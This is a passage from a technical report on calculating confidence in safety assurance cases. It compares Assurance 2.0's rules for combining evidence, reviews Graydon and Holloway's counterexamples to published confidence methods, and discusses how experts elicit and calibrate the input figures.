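The product of doubts method multiplies the doubts in the subclaims to get the doubt in the parent claim. If confidence is 95% in the testing subclaim and 90% in the static analysis subclaim, the doubt in the parent claim is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence in it is 99.5%. The logical check still requires both subclaims to be true, even though the calculation gives the parent claim more confidence than either of them. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is a large departure from the usual way of combining logic with probability.

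If one subclaim removes only concerns that the other also removes, it adds nothing, and confidence in the parent claim is the larger of the two figures. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments in themselves, but recommend the rule as a cautious fallback when nobody can justify independence. For testing and static analysis, the rule gives 95%.

Multiplying doubts is also valid only if the assessor started with no confidence. The drawing reflects this starting point, because it shows confidence as the share of concerns that the evidence has removed. But the method takes its figures for evidence from the posterior, which includes any confidence the assessor had beforehand, so multiplying two posterior doubts counts that earlier confidence twice.

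The easy tests from the discussion of Good's measure show how much this can matter. Passing one test raised confidence only from 98% to 98.7%. If the detector passes a second, independent test of the same kind, Bayes' theorem gives 99.2%, while the product of doubts gives 99.98%, which leaves about one fiftieth as much doubt. In the main detector example, where the assessor started at 50%, the two methods nearly agree, with 99.4% from Bayes' theorem and 99.5% from the product of doubts.

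A team that uses confirmation measures properly should reject the easy tests before calculating anything. But stronger evidence has the same problem when the claim already seemed likely. The assessor can avoid this by entering the share of the original doubt that each item of evidence removes, instead of the posterior probability.

### Separate parts of a claim

Some steps divide a claim into parts, such as different hazards, components or operating conditions. Each subclaim then removes concerns from its own part of the rectangle. The parts have weights that add up to one, according to how much of the total concern lies in each, and the rule is a weighted average:

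confidence in the parent claim = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

In the example that Bloomfield and Rushby give, a system has two hazards. The argument needs three parts, because the hazards could also occur together. The assessors put 60% of the risk on hazard 1 alone, 30% on hazard 2 alone and 10% on everything else, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%. The result is

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 90.5%

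Overall confidence can exceed 80% because, in this rule, the 80% is the share of concerns removed within the third part. That part held only 10% of the total concern, so its remaining doubt is 0.1 × 0.20 = 2%. The other two parts leave 6% and 1.5%, so the total doubt is 9.5%. If the 80% were instead confidence that the third subclaim is true, confidence in the system's safety could not exceed 80%, because the system is safe only if all three subclaims are true.

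So the weighted average is a sum of doubts, with each doubt first multiplied by its weight. An assessor who means 80% as the ordinary probability that the third subclaim is true should not multiply the remaining 20% doubt by a weight. If all three figures are ordinary probabilities, the product rule gives 68.4% and the sum of doubts gives 65%. The weighted average does suit ordinary probabilities when only one part can apply, as in a claim about a single trip that will take place in either wet or dry weather.

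The two meanings are easy to confuse. In their argument about software testing, Bloomfield and Rushby average 99% for the specification, 97% for the test results and 92% for the test oracle, and get 96% for the correctness of the software. But these subclaims are not separate parts of the software's correctness, which a reader could not tell from the diagram alone. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the average ignores how the subclaims depend on one another, and then replace it with their test oracle network.

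### Steps that depend on earlier ones

In other arguments, each subclaim matters only if the previous ones are true. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a car will stop for pedestrians. The detector has to report the pedestrian in time, the control software has to respond to the report by braking, and the brakes have to stop the car. The probability that all three subclaims are true is a chain of conditional probabilities:

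P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The assessor estimates how likely the software is to brake if it receives a timely report, and ignores what it would do without one. If the subclaims already have this conditional form, the chain is the same as the old product rule. A frontier AI argument in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* has subclaims of this form, so the product is exact for it. When a step has more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend drawing a Bayesian network for it.

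Assurance 2.0 presents all its rules as variants of one construction, but the chain rule does not fit that description well. It calculates the probability that every subclaim is true, while the rules for diverse evidence calculate how much the subclaims cover together.

### The same inputs under every rule

An assessor can put limits on the probability that all of a set of claims are true, or that at least one is, without knowing how the claims depend on one another. These limits are called Fréchet bounds. The last column gives these bounds for three claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

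| Probability that | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Range here |
|---|---|---|---|
| All n claims are true | Sum of the confidences minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative | The smallest confidence | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| At least one is true | The largest confidence | Sum of the confidences, or 1 if that is greater | 0.90 to 1 |

Three of the rules are Fréchet bounds. The sum-of-doubts rule gives the lowest possible probability that all the claims are true. Taking the largest confidence gives the lowest possible probability that at least one is true. The weighted average corresponds to the highest possible probability that at least one is true, with each confidence scaled by its weight, because separate parts have no overlap to subtract.

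Bloomfield and Rushby apply all their rules to these three confidences. The chain needs two conditional figures, for which they use 0.89 and 0.95.

| Rule | What it assumes | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All needed, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 |
| Product | All needed, independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | Each depends on the ones before | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
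| Plain average | Separate parts, equal weights | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | Separate parts, unequal weights | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 |
| Largest | Support overlaps completely | Largest of the three | 0.90 |
| Product of doubts | Independent support | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 0.997 |

The December 2025 edition has an error in the weighted average. It gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.865, but the sum is 0.86. The printed total is correct only if the last two confidences are swapped, as they are in this report.

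The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150. The results of the first three rules lie within the range for all the claims being true, and those of the last two lie within the range for at least one being true. The two averages fall between these two ranges, which is possible only because their inputs mean something different.

The differences grow over several levels. In the earlier argument with 256 items at 99%, confidence in the top claim is 85% if every step takes a plain average of its subclaims, and 99% if every step uses the product of doubts. Both calculations also multiply by the sideclaim at each step. The old product rule gave less than 8% from the same inputs.

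An assessor therefore needs a good reason for choosing one rule over another. The diagram does not provide one, because Assurance 2.0 uses the same block, called a decomposition, for all these kinds of step. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying the alternatives when the dependence is unclear, and investigating further if the result changes significantly. It would also help to record the chosen rule and the reason for it in the step's justification before anyone calculates the result, because otherwise a team that needs 90% can look for a rule that produces it.

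### Multiplying by the sideclaim

After combining the subclaims, the method multiplies the result by confidence in the sideclaim. The reason comes from the logical form of a step, in which the sideclaim and the subclaims together imply the parent claim. The probability that all these premises are true is

P(sideclaim) × P(subclaims given sideclaim)

Bloomfield and Rushby expect that confidence in the subclaims usually won't depend on the sideclaim, so the assessor can estimate the two separately. In one example, the subclaim is that tests reached the required coverage of the code, and the sideclaim is that the testers measured coverage on the code that runs. Measuring it on the source code instead would make the sideclaim false without changing how well the testers followed their procedure. The assessor can also include a factor for an uncertain inference. With 80% confidence in a subclaim,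 90% in the sideclaim and 95% in the inference, confidence in the parent claim is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 68.4%.

For the pedestrian detector, the track tests and the simulation tests are two supports for the same claim, and the sideclaim is that the labelled data is sound. If the tests are independent once the labels are sound, the result is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.10) × 0.90 = 0.995 × 0.90 = 89.6%

Without independence, the cautious rule gives 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. More tests could not raise the figure above 90%, because they would all use the same labels. This limit is a useful safeguard when multiplying doubts, which can otherwise produce absurdly high confidence. For example, ten independent supports at 95% would leave a doubt of about one in ten trillion.

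The safeguard works only if the sideclaim about the labels is applied once, at the step that combines the two tests. Assurance 2.0 often attaches sideclaims to individual items of evidence. Here, that would mean multiplying the confidence from each test by 0.90 before combining them, which would give 97.2%. This is the same mistake as discounting each test separately in a Dempster-Shafer calculation.

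The Bayesian network gave 92.4% for the same detector. Most of the difference comes from how each method handles bad labels. Multiplication assigns the claim zero confidence in that case, while the network returns to the assessor's starting confidence of 50%. The network's treatment is more realistic, because a detector can be good even if its test data is worthless.

### When extra evidence seems to do harm

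The testing and static analysis example uses the same three numbers as the detector, with a different sideclaim. Testing gives 95% confidence that the code contains no unreachable parts, static analysis gives 90%, and the assessor is 90% confident that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent. The result is again 0.995 × 0.90, which Bloomfield and Rushby give as 89.5%. This is 5.5 percentage points below the 95% for testing alone, although they comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low.

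Favourable evidence can genuinely lower confidence, as Littlewood and Wright showed, but that is not what happens here. If the two methods turn out not to be independent, the static analysis may add nothing, but the tests have still passed. Suppose confidence is still 95% in that case. The law of total probability adds the two possibilities together:

0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.8955 + 0.095 = 99.05%

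Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim keeps the first term and drops the second. The dropped term cannot be negative, so the product is a cautious lower bound on confidence in the parent claim. The bound is more cautious when the parent claim is likely to hold even if the sideclaim fails. Bad labels undermine both of the detector's tests, so the dropped term is fairly small. If independence fails, the argument loses only the extra benefit of having two methods, so the dropped term is almost as large as it could be.

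The bound also requires the assessor to judge the sideclaim after seeing the evidence. For example, an assessor might start with only 20% confidence in the detector. If the labels were certainly sound, the track tests alone would raise this confidence to 82.6% and the simulation tests alone would raise it to 69.2%. Combining these by the product of doubts and multiplying by 90% for the labels gives 85.2%, but the Bayesian network gives 75.3%. The assessor expected the detector to fail, so two passes make bad labels a more likely explanation, and confidence in the labels drops from 90% to 71%. Multiplying by the original 90% ignores this drop, so the supposed lower bound is too high.

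A low but valid bound is safe for deciding whether confidence exceeds a threshold, but it is much less suitable for comparing options, one of the main uses Bloomfield and Rushby propose for these numbers. A team that compared 95% for testing alone with 89.5% for testing plus static analysis would conclude that it should drop the static analysis. By this calculation, adding static analysis is worthwhile only if confidence in the sideclaim is above 0.95 / 0.995, or about 95.5%.

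Multiplication also brings back some of the earlier loss of confidence, which now grows with the depth of the argument instead of the number of items at the bottom. If an argument has eight levels and each step has a sideclaim with 97% confidence, confidence in the top claim can't exceed 0.97⁸ ≈ 78%, even if every subclaim alongside those sideclaims is certain.

Assessors could correct much of this by also estimating, for each important step, their confidence in the parent claim if the sideclaim is false. If the sideclaim is that a list of hazards is complete, that confidence might be close to zero, and multiplication would then be nearly right. If the sideclaim is that two good methods are independent, it should be at least the confidence from the better method alone. Bloomfield and Rushby already use total probability this way for the whole argument, combining the risk if the argument is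 correct with the risk if it is not.

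## When do the calculations give implausible answers?

Papers that propose a way to calculate confidence usually include a worked example with a believable result. Such an example can't show that the method works in general, but a single implausible result shows that it can fail. Graydon and Holloway looked for implausible results in late 2015. They published a NASA report in 2016 and a journal version in 2017, and researchers proposing newer methods now use their counterexamples as a test.

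### Twelve methods and nine counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway found twelve methods in fifteen papers by searching databases, following references and reading through the work of selected researchers. Five methods use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or related theories, and one, by Yamamoto, averages grades from −2 to 2. They tried to find every method rather than draw a representative sample, so their results don't estimate how often such methods fail.

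For each method, they first tried to reproduce the published example, then changed it to look for an implausible answer. They kept the original weights, rules and kinds of input wherever they could, so that nobody could easily dismiss a counterexample as misuse of the method.

Graydon and Holloway reproduced ten of the examples at least in part, often with difficulty. They had to work out Zeng and colleagues' intended rule from the results because the equations contained typing errors, and they recovered Denney and colleagues' inputs by trial and error. Cyra and Górski had not published their scaling functions but gave access to their software. Duan and colleagues confirmed a mistake in one of their own printed figures.

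Nine of the twelve methods gave an implausible answer. The other three did not, but this is little evidence in their favour. Neither Guo nor Guiochet had published a worked example that anyone could reproduce. Hobbs and Lloyd had published one, but Graydon and Holloway did not understand its claims well enough to change them sensibly. They also point out that Guiochet's printed formula for a claim that needs all its supports does not match his table of values.

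### One bad hazard among twenty-one

The clearest counterexample concerns masking, in which strong support for some claims hides missing or contrary evidence for another. It starts from the example by Ayoub and colleagues, where the top claim is that the developers have dealt with every hazard. Graydon and Holloway increase the number of hazards from two to 21. Formal verification supports twenty of the claims, each with a sufficiency of 0.8. The claim about the last hazard scores 0.815. With equal weights, the top claim gets

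(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose that someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof does not show what it should. The assessor changes that hazard's sufficiency to 0.05 and its insufficiency to 0.90. The top claim gets

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

Uncertainty in the top claim is still only 0.096, so the argument passes Ayoub's test, which compares uncertainty with sufficiency. This happens because each hazard contributes one twenty-first of the average. Losing all the support for one of the twenty hazards therefore lowers the result by at most 0.8 / 21, or 0.038, and the effect is smaller still in systems with more hazards.

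Similar failures occur with other rules:

| Method | The bad news | Top claim before | Top claim after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub | The evidence for one of 21 hazards is worthless | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| Denney | A critical airspeed probe fails too often | "High" most likely | "Medium" most likely |
| Duan | A software test fails, though a proof succeeds | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Yamamoto | An engineer thinks one of ten hazards is probably not under control | 2.00 out of 2 | 1.85 out of 2 |
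| Zeng | One of four software requirements has almost no support | 98.8% on "very high" | 97.3% on "very high" |

These implausible answers have different causes. Denney and colleagues take a weighted average. In Graydon and Holloway's reconstruction, the probe carries a quarter of the weight and the appropriateness of the argument's context only an eighth, so using evidence from an entirely different system could lower the result only slightly. Under Zeng's rule, the three well-supported requirements outweigh the fourth.

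In Duan's example, the proof and the failed test leave a belief of 0.49 that the software works as intended. The top claim still gets 0.90 because an "or" combines the software with the timer interlock. Multiplying the beliefs in the software and the interlock instead gives about 0.39. Adding a weak code inspection that found no problems raises belief in the software to 0.51, although inspecting the source code might well miss whatever made the test fail.

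Graydon and Holloway worry that a team will see a high figure for the top claim and decide not to investigate the failed test, but they don't consider masking a fatal flaw. They expect defenders to say that a method can be accurate in most cases and fail only in unusual ones. They accept that this is possible, but say that showing it would require studies of typical analysts and arguments. It is also not unusual for one of many hazards to be badly controlled, and a safety assessment should catch that situation.

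### Does a logical check prevent masking?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these cases can't arise in Assurance 2.0, because assessors calculate confidence only after the argument has passed its logical check. Nobody would judge a claim with a confidence of 0.05 to be true, so the top claim would be unsupported and the developers would have to repair the argument. They would also have to resolve any failed test before any calculation.

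This handles the extreme cases well, but only because of the check, not the arithmetic. The Assurance 2.0 rule for separate parts of a claim is also a weighted average, and with equal weights it gives the same 0.765. Ayoub and colleagues could get much the same protection by rejecting any argument in which some claim falls below a minimum.

A harder test uses a subclaim that is weak enough to matter but strong enough to pass. Suppose that assessors are 99% confident about twenty hazards and 80% confident about the other one. Assurance 2.0 has no published cut-off, but Bloomfield and Rushby calculate with an 80% subclaim in their own example about hazards, so this one should pass too. With equal weights, the result is

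(20 × 0.99 + 0.80) / 21 = 98.1%

If the assessors were 99% confident about every hazard, the result would be 99%. The weak hazard lowers the result by less than one percentage point, so a team that needs 95% would not notice the weak hazard from the result.

The 98.1% is right if the figures are shares of concern, but not if they are ordinary probabilities. For independent hazards, the probability that all 21 are under control is only

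0.99²⁰ × 0.80 = 65.4%

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one subclaim among many, and that the logical check does not highlight a subclaim judged true with less certainty than the rest. They expect the probabilities to reveal such subclaims. This works for someone who reads the figure on every claim, since 80% stands out in a list of 99s, but not for someone who reads only the top figure. In this example, the weak hazard accounts for half of the remaining doubt. Reporting the lowest confidence beside the top figure would make the weak hazard much harder to miss. Oberkampf and colleagues report the minimum score along with the mean for the same reason.

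### Small doubts that swamp the result

Multiplying beliefs avoids masking but can make confidence implausibly low. Cyra and Górski multiply beliefs when a claim needs all its premises. Graydon and Holloway gave Cyra and Górski's software an argument with twenty hazards. The assessor was certain that four were under control, had very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about three. The software rated the system's safety "with very low confidence acceptable".

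An assessor may have small doubts about each of a system's twenty hazards. The software gives the same rating to a second system for which the assessor is certain about nineteen hazards but has almost no evidence about the other one. Any threshold that rejects the second system therefore also rejects the first, even though only the first system's doubts are normal.

Part of the problem may be the scale and not the multiplication. Cyra and Górski convert "very high confidence" to 0.8 and "high confidence" to 0.6 before their scaling adjustment. If these were independent probabilities, the chance that all twenty hazards are under control really would be tiny:

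0.8¹³ × 0.6³ = 1.2%

An engineer who uses "very high" to mean 99% and "high" to mean 95% would get 75% from the same product. The counterexample therefore shows that the words, the numbers and the rule are inconsistent with each other, but not that multiplying is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby treat it as a fair criticism of their former product rule, which they gave up for general use for much the same reason.

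### Why the number of hazards changes the answer

Analysts choose how finely to divide hazards. They can treat "the detector misses a pedestrian" as one hazard, or divide it into misses at crossings, at junctions and between parked cars. This choice doesn't change the system or the evidence, so it shouldn't change confidence much.

Graydon and Holloway test this by merging hazards 1 to 19 in the Ayoub example into a single hazard and keeping the worthless evidence for hazard 20. They report that sufficiency falls from 0.765 to 0.079, which turns an acceptable argument into an unacceptable one. But this figure contains a slip. Only three hazards remain, and their scores add up to 1.665. Dividing by 21 gives the printed 0.079, while dividing by three, as the rule requires, gives

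(0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555

The corrected uncertainty is 0.075 instead of the printed 0.868, so the argument would probably still pass Ayoub's test and the verdict would not change. But a fall from 0.765 to 0.555 for the same system is still a serious fault.

Their version for Yamamoto's method has no such slip. The system has ten hazards, with excellent evidence for nine and poor evidence for one. The top claim scores 1.85, which rounds to "strongly satisfied". Merging the nine hazards into one lowers the score to 1.25, which rounds to "satisfied".

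Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with two subclaims at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If ten smaller subclaims replace the first, each also at 95%, the average becomes

(10 × 0.95 + 0.50) / 11 = 90.9%

They consider this contrived for two reasons. An argument usually divides into parts naturally, so the choice is rarely arbitrary. And if someone divided a part further, confidence in the pieces would change to compensate. For example, if a team splits one test campaign into ten, each small campaign justifies less confidence than the whole.

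The second reason holds for splitting a test campaign, which leaves less evidence in each piece, but not for splitting a hazard, which makes each claim easier to satisfy. If a proof gives 95% confidence that a dangerous state can't occur, confidence that any tenth of that state can't occur must be at least 95%. To keep the average at 72.5%, confidence in each tenth would have to fall to about 75%.

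There is a better answer, which is to split the weight along with the hazard. The two original subclaims had a weight of 0.5 each, so each of the ten pieces should get 0.05:

10 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 72.5%

The next table applies three rules to the same example:

| Subclaims | Average, equal weights | Average, original weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 50% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 47.5% |
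| The first split into ten at 95% | 90.9% | 72.5% | 29.9% |
| The second split into ten at 50% | 54.1% | 72.5% | 0.1% |

With equal weights, a team could raise its result by dividing its best-supported hazards into smaller ones. Multiplying treats the ten pieces as independent, although one proof covers all of them and they would probably all hold or all fail together. An assessor who wants to multiply has to keep the joint confidence in the ten pieces at 95%.

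Keeping the weights also repairs the Ayoub example. If the merged hazard has a weight of 19/21, sufficiency returns to 0.765. But someone then has to justify the weights. Hazard 20 had a weight of 1/21 only because the analysts happened to list 21 hazards. If it accounted for half of the total risk, sufficiency would be

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.425

Graydon and Holloway note that every paper that gave weights for an argument over hazards used equal ones, and none explained how to choose them. Equal weights are rarely right, because hazards differ in how often they lead to accidents and how bad those accidents are. Bloomfield and Rushby weight each part by its share of the total concern, which is much better because dividing a hazard then divides its weight too. The assessors must still estimate how much harm each hazard would cause, and how often, before they know how well the developers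 have controlled it. An error in these estimates can matter more than an error in any single confidence figure.

Graydon and Holloway suggest a practical test for this sensitivity. Researchers could give several people the details of one system, ask each to write an acceptable argument for it, and apply the same method to all the arguments. If the results differ substantially, they depend on how people write the arguments and not only on the system.

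### A network that barely notices a bad hazard analysis

The network of Zhao and colleagues concerns a system with two known hazards, A and B. The assessor is 90% confident that the developers have eliminated both, and 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete. The network gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway then change only the confidence that the list is complete:

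| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

Someone who is almost sure that the list has gaps should not be 86% confident in the system. The cause is one of the network's probability tables. An incomplete list makes the premises inadequate only if information about the missing hazards is obtainable, and then only 20% of the time. Since the chance that such information is obtainable is also 20%, the last row of the table is

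0.90 × (1 − 0.999 × 0.20 × 0.20) = 86.4%

If the information can't be obtained, the network treats the premises as adequate. This is a poor way to judge whether the system is safe, because an unknown hazard can still hurt people. It might be fair if the aim were to judge whether the analysts did their job, since they can't be blamed for missing what they could not have known.

The printed inputs give an 85% chance that the information is obtainable, but only 20% reproduces the published results. With 85%, the last row would be 74.7%, which is still much too high. Even if the missing information were certain to be obtainable, confidence could not fall below 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%. Zhao and colleagues call the table "very arbitrary" and want experts to discuss it in practice, so a defender could blame the numbers and not the method. However, the method requires users to apply the same pattern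 at every argument step, and it includes no check that would show them they had filled in a table badly.

Bloomfield and Rushby blame the use of one standard network for every argument. In Assurance 2.0, completeness would be a sideclaim, and assessors would multiply by their confidence in it. This gives 89.9% for the optimistic assessor and 76.5% for the original one, which are sensible figures. The pessimistic argument would fail the logical check. If someone calculated anyway, the result would be 0.09%. (They print 0.009%, because they misquote the 0.1% as 0.01%.)

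The 0.09% is only a lower bound, as is any result of multiplying by confidence in a sideclaim. If the assessor gives a system like this a 40% chance of being safe even when the list is incomplete, the law of total probability gives an overall chance of about 40%. Compared with that, the network's answer was 46 percentage points too high, and the multiplied answer is 40 points too low.

The calculation in Duan's example leaves out this doubt. The statement that the developers have identified all causes of overradiation is in a box for background information, and the calculation uses only claims and evidence. The calculated confidence in the top claim would therefore be the same however poor the search for causes had been.

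### Two very different systems with the same score

One of the patterns in the SERENE manual calculates safety from two nodes, the frequency of failures and their severity. Graydon and Holloway invent two systems with four kinds of failure each:

| Frequency | Severity in the good system | Severity in the bad system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 100,000 |
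| 1 in a billion | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000,000,000 | 10 |

Multiplying each frequency by its severity and adding the results gives a risk of about 1 for the good system and 1,000,000 for the bad one. (Graydon and Holloway print 10 for the good system, which doesn't affect their point.) But both systems have the same four frequencies and the same four severities. An analyst who fills in the two nodes separately therefore enters identical figures for both, and the network gives both systems the same safety rating.

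The network no longer records which severity belongs to which frequency. Pairing them at random gives an expected risk of about 250,000 for either system, which is far too high for the good one and about a quarter of the correct value for the bad one. An analyst could fix this by calculating the risk of each kind of failure first and then adding the results, or by connecting the two nodes with an arrow. The fault is therefore in this pattern, since Bayesian networks in general can represent the difference between the systems.

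The counterexample for Nair and colleagues targets the questions in their checklist rather than the arithmetic. The checklist for a hazard log asks whether its checker was independent of its writer, whether attendance records exist, and whether there is information on the competence of the staff. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long record of incompetence, who work independently and attended all the workshops. The truthful answer to every question is "absolutely", even the one about competence, because a record of incompetence is also information on competence. The method then gives very high confidence in the log. Better wording would fix this question, but no formula can detect that a question asks whether a record exists when it should ask what the record contains.

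### What does the belief refer to?

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, attribute these counterexamples to several causes. Some are flaws in the theories, such as Dempster-Shafer rules that behave badly when they combine many beliefs. Another is that the methods accept any argument, including contradictory or ambiguous ones. Their most basic criticism is that none of the methods defines what it means for a claim to be true, for a conclusion to follow from its premises or for evidence to support a claim. Each expert therefore has to use their own definition, so figures from different experts are not comparable.

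Ayoub's "sufficiency of 0.8" could mean a share of concern or a probability, so no one can tell whether averaging is the right rule for it. The same applies to "very high confidence" in Cyra and Górski's scale.

Nešić and colleagues propose a remedy in three parts. They define the missing terms using formal logic, in which a claim is a formula that is either true or false of a given model of the world. They set rules that an argument in GSN has to satisfy before anyone calculates. And they calculate only a lower limit on belief in the conclusion:

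P(conclusion given all premises true) × P(all premises true)

The method proposed by Nešić and colleagues leaves out the chance that the conclusion is true even though a premise is false, as multiplication by a sideclaim does in Assurance 2.0. Experts therefore no longer have to estimate that chance. Nešić and colleagues report that the method gives the expected results on Graydon and Holloway's variants.

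Masking disappears because the probability that all the premises are true can't exceed the probability of the weakest one. A 5% belief that hazard 20 is under control limits the top claim to 5%, and a 0.1% belief that the hazard list is complete limits it to 0.1%. But the lower limit brings back the problem with small doubts. If 21 independent hazards each have a belief of about 0.8, the limit is below 1% even when nothing is wrong with the evidence. A reader can't tell whether such a low figure results from one serious problem or many ordinary doubts.

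Nešić and colleagues leave out the chance that a conclusion is true when a premise is false, arguing that if this can happen, the argument has more premises than it needs. That reasoning doesn't hold for diverse evidence. A detector that fails its simulation tests might still meet its required miss rate, but the tests are worth having.

The formal definitions are also of limited help, because engineers write safety cases in ordinary language, and Nešić and colleagues use a formal language in its place only to derive their formulas. Two assessors can agree that a claim is true when the model satisfies it and still disagree about what "adequately mitigated" requires. Their figures would be comparable only if they settled that in the wording of the claim.

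Another response is to limit how many beliefs a method combines at once. Wang and colleagues (2019) improved one of the criticised Dempster-Shafer methods by allowing at most two premises in each argument step, though Nešić and colleagues doubt that real safety cases can follow this rule. An argument over 21 hazards would need 20 steps, and the analysts would have to decide which hazards to pair first. If each step took a plain average, a hazard near the top of the argument would count for much more than one near the bottom, so the result would again depend on how the analysts arranged the argument.

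## Where do the input numbers come from, and do assessors trust the results?

A calculated confidence figure depends on what the assessor enters. Depending on the method, an assessor has to supply some or all of the following:

- confidence in each item at the edge of the argument, such as the 95% for the detector's track tests
- weights for how much each subclaim matters to its parent claim
- conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a bad detector passes a test
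- a rule for combining the subclaims at each argument step

Bayesian networks rely mostly on conditional probabilities, and most Dempster-Shafer methods rely on weights and rules. Assurance 2.0 uses rules and sometimes weights, and needs a confidence figure for every sideclaim.

### How much work is it?

Graydon and Holloway counted the inputs for two of the more demanding methods. An analyst using the method of Zhao and colleagues has to set up twelve network nodes, supply nine probabilities and fill in one conditional probability table for every argument step. Six of the nodes cover possible exceptions due to people, machines, methods, materials, the environment and measurement. The published example sets all six to zero.

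Nair and colleagues require a diagram of at least 51 GSN elements for each item of evidence. An argument with 132 items, the number Diemert and Weber used as typical, would need at least 6,732 elements. Software draws the diagrams from answers the assessor types in, but Graydon and Holloway point out that collecting those answers could be expensive.

Lighter methods also take a lot of work on a full-sized argument. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* gives the number of inputs that two of them need. Hobbs and Lloyd's network needs two for each item at the edge of the argument and two for each parent claim. A newer Dempster-Shafer method by Idmessaoud and colleagues needs four and three, respectively. An industrial argument can have about 500 nodes, so it would need about 1,000 inputs for the network and between 1,500 and 2,000 for the Dempster-Shafer method. If each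 input took five minutes, 1,000 of them would take one person about two working weeks, and reaching a consensus would take several people.

Some inputs need more care than others because they affect the result more. In the Assurance 2.0 calculation for the pedestrian detector, lowering confidence in the labelled data from 90% to 80% lowers the result from 89.6% to 79.6%. Lowering confidence in the simulation tests by the same amount lowers it only to 89.1%. A team could therefore start with rough figures for every input, vary them one at a time, and then carefully estimate only the few that change the result most.

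### Where experts get their figures

Engineers can look up failure rates for many physical components. Graydon and Holloway found no comparable source for how well a kind of evidence supports a kind of claim, or for how strong an inference is. Many of the papers they surveyed call for expert judgement instead, but none gives substantial evidence that the experts' figures are good enough.

Denney and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a prior from judgement alone is a problem. They suggest starting from a goal, asking questions that would show whether the team has met it, and finding measurements to answer them. This could produce useful data, such as how many errors reviewers found in a proof, but someone would still have to decide how much confidence to place in a proof with, for example, three corrected errors.

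Experts also need to know exactly what they are rating. In the methods of Ayoub, Duan and Yamamoto, they rate the evidence apart from any claim. But the detector's track tests could be strong evidence for a claim about daylight and worthless for one about night driving, so no single rating would be right.

An opinion with precise numbers can still be ambiguous, because the amount of evidence it represents depends on the equations used. In Duan's example, an assessor gives a formal verification result a belief of 0.70, a disbelief of 0.20 and an uncertainty of 0.10. Under the equations Duan and colleagues used, this belief represents seven favourable items of evidence. Under Jøsang's later equations it represents fourteen, which gives a narrower beta distribution. Duan and colleagues told Graydon and Holloway that they used the older equations because they came across them first. An assessor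 who enters the three numbers is unlikely to know which amount of evidence they imply.

### Asking experts carefully

Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for getting probabilities from experts while limiting known biases. A facilitator words each question so that it has a definite answer, and asks every expert to write down an estimate and the reasons for it before any discussion. This is because people tend to move towards the first number they hear or the view of the most senior person in the room. The experts then compare their reasons and may revise their estimates.

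Zeng and colleagues recommend one such procedure, the Delphi method, for estimating confidence in the claims that rest directly on evidence. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. If the answers converge, the experts may have learned from each other or just conformed, so the spread of the first-round answers is worth keeping.

Zeng and colleagues recommend setting the weights with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which experts compare subclaims two at a time. If hazard A matters three times as much as hazard B, and B twice as much as C, then A should matter six times as much as C, and the weights are 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. If an expert says instead that A matters only twice as much as C, the judgments are inconsistent, and the method measures by how much. The drawback is that n subclaims require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or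 210 for 21 hazards. The weights in the published example, such as 0.312 and 0.188, are also much more precise than anyone's sense of importance.

These procedures make estimates more orderly, but they don't measure calibration, which shows whether the estimates are right. An assessor is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims they give 90% confidence turn out to be true. In Roger Cooke's classical model, a well-known elicitation method, experts also answer test questions whose answers the facilitator can check, and those who do better get more weight. The scoring also has to reward informative estimates, because if nine in ten claims are true, someone who says 90% every time is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

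### Why are there so few outcomes to check against?

A team can calibrate its assessors on small claims. Before an audit of the detector's labels, for example, each engineer could write down their confidence that the audit will find fewer than ten missing pedestrians. Suppose an engineer gives 99% confidence to 100 such claims. About one will be false if the engineer is well calibrated, and about five if the engineer is right only 95% of the time, so a hundred claims are usually enough to notice the overconfidence.

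The top claim of a safety case is much harder to check. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, but it fails once in 5,000. With ten demands a year for thirty years, the system has a 94% chance of never failing, compared with 97% for a system exactly at the claimed limit. The operating record would almost certainly not show that the claim was false.

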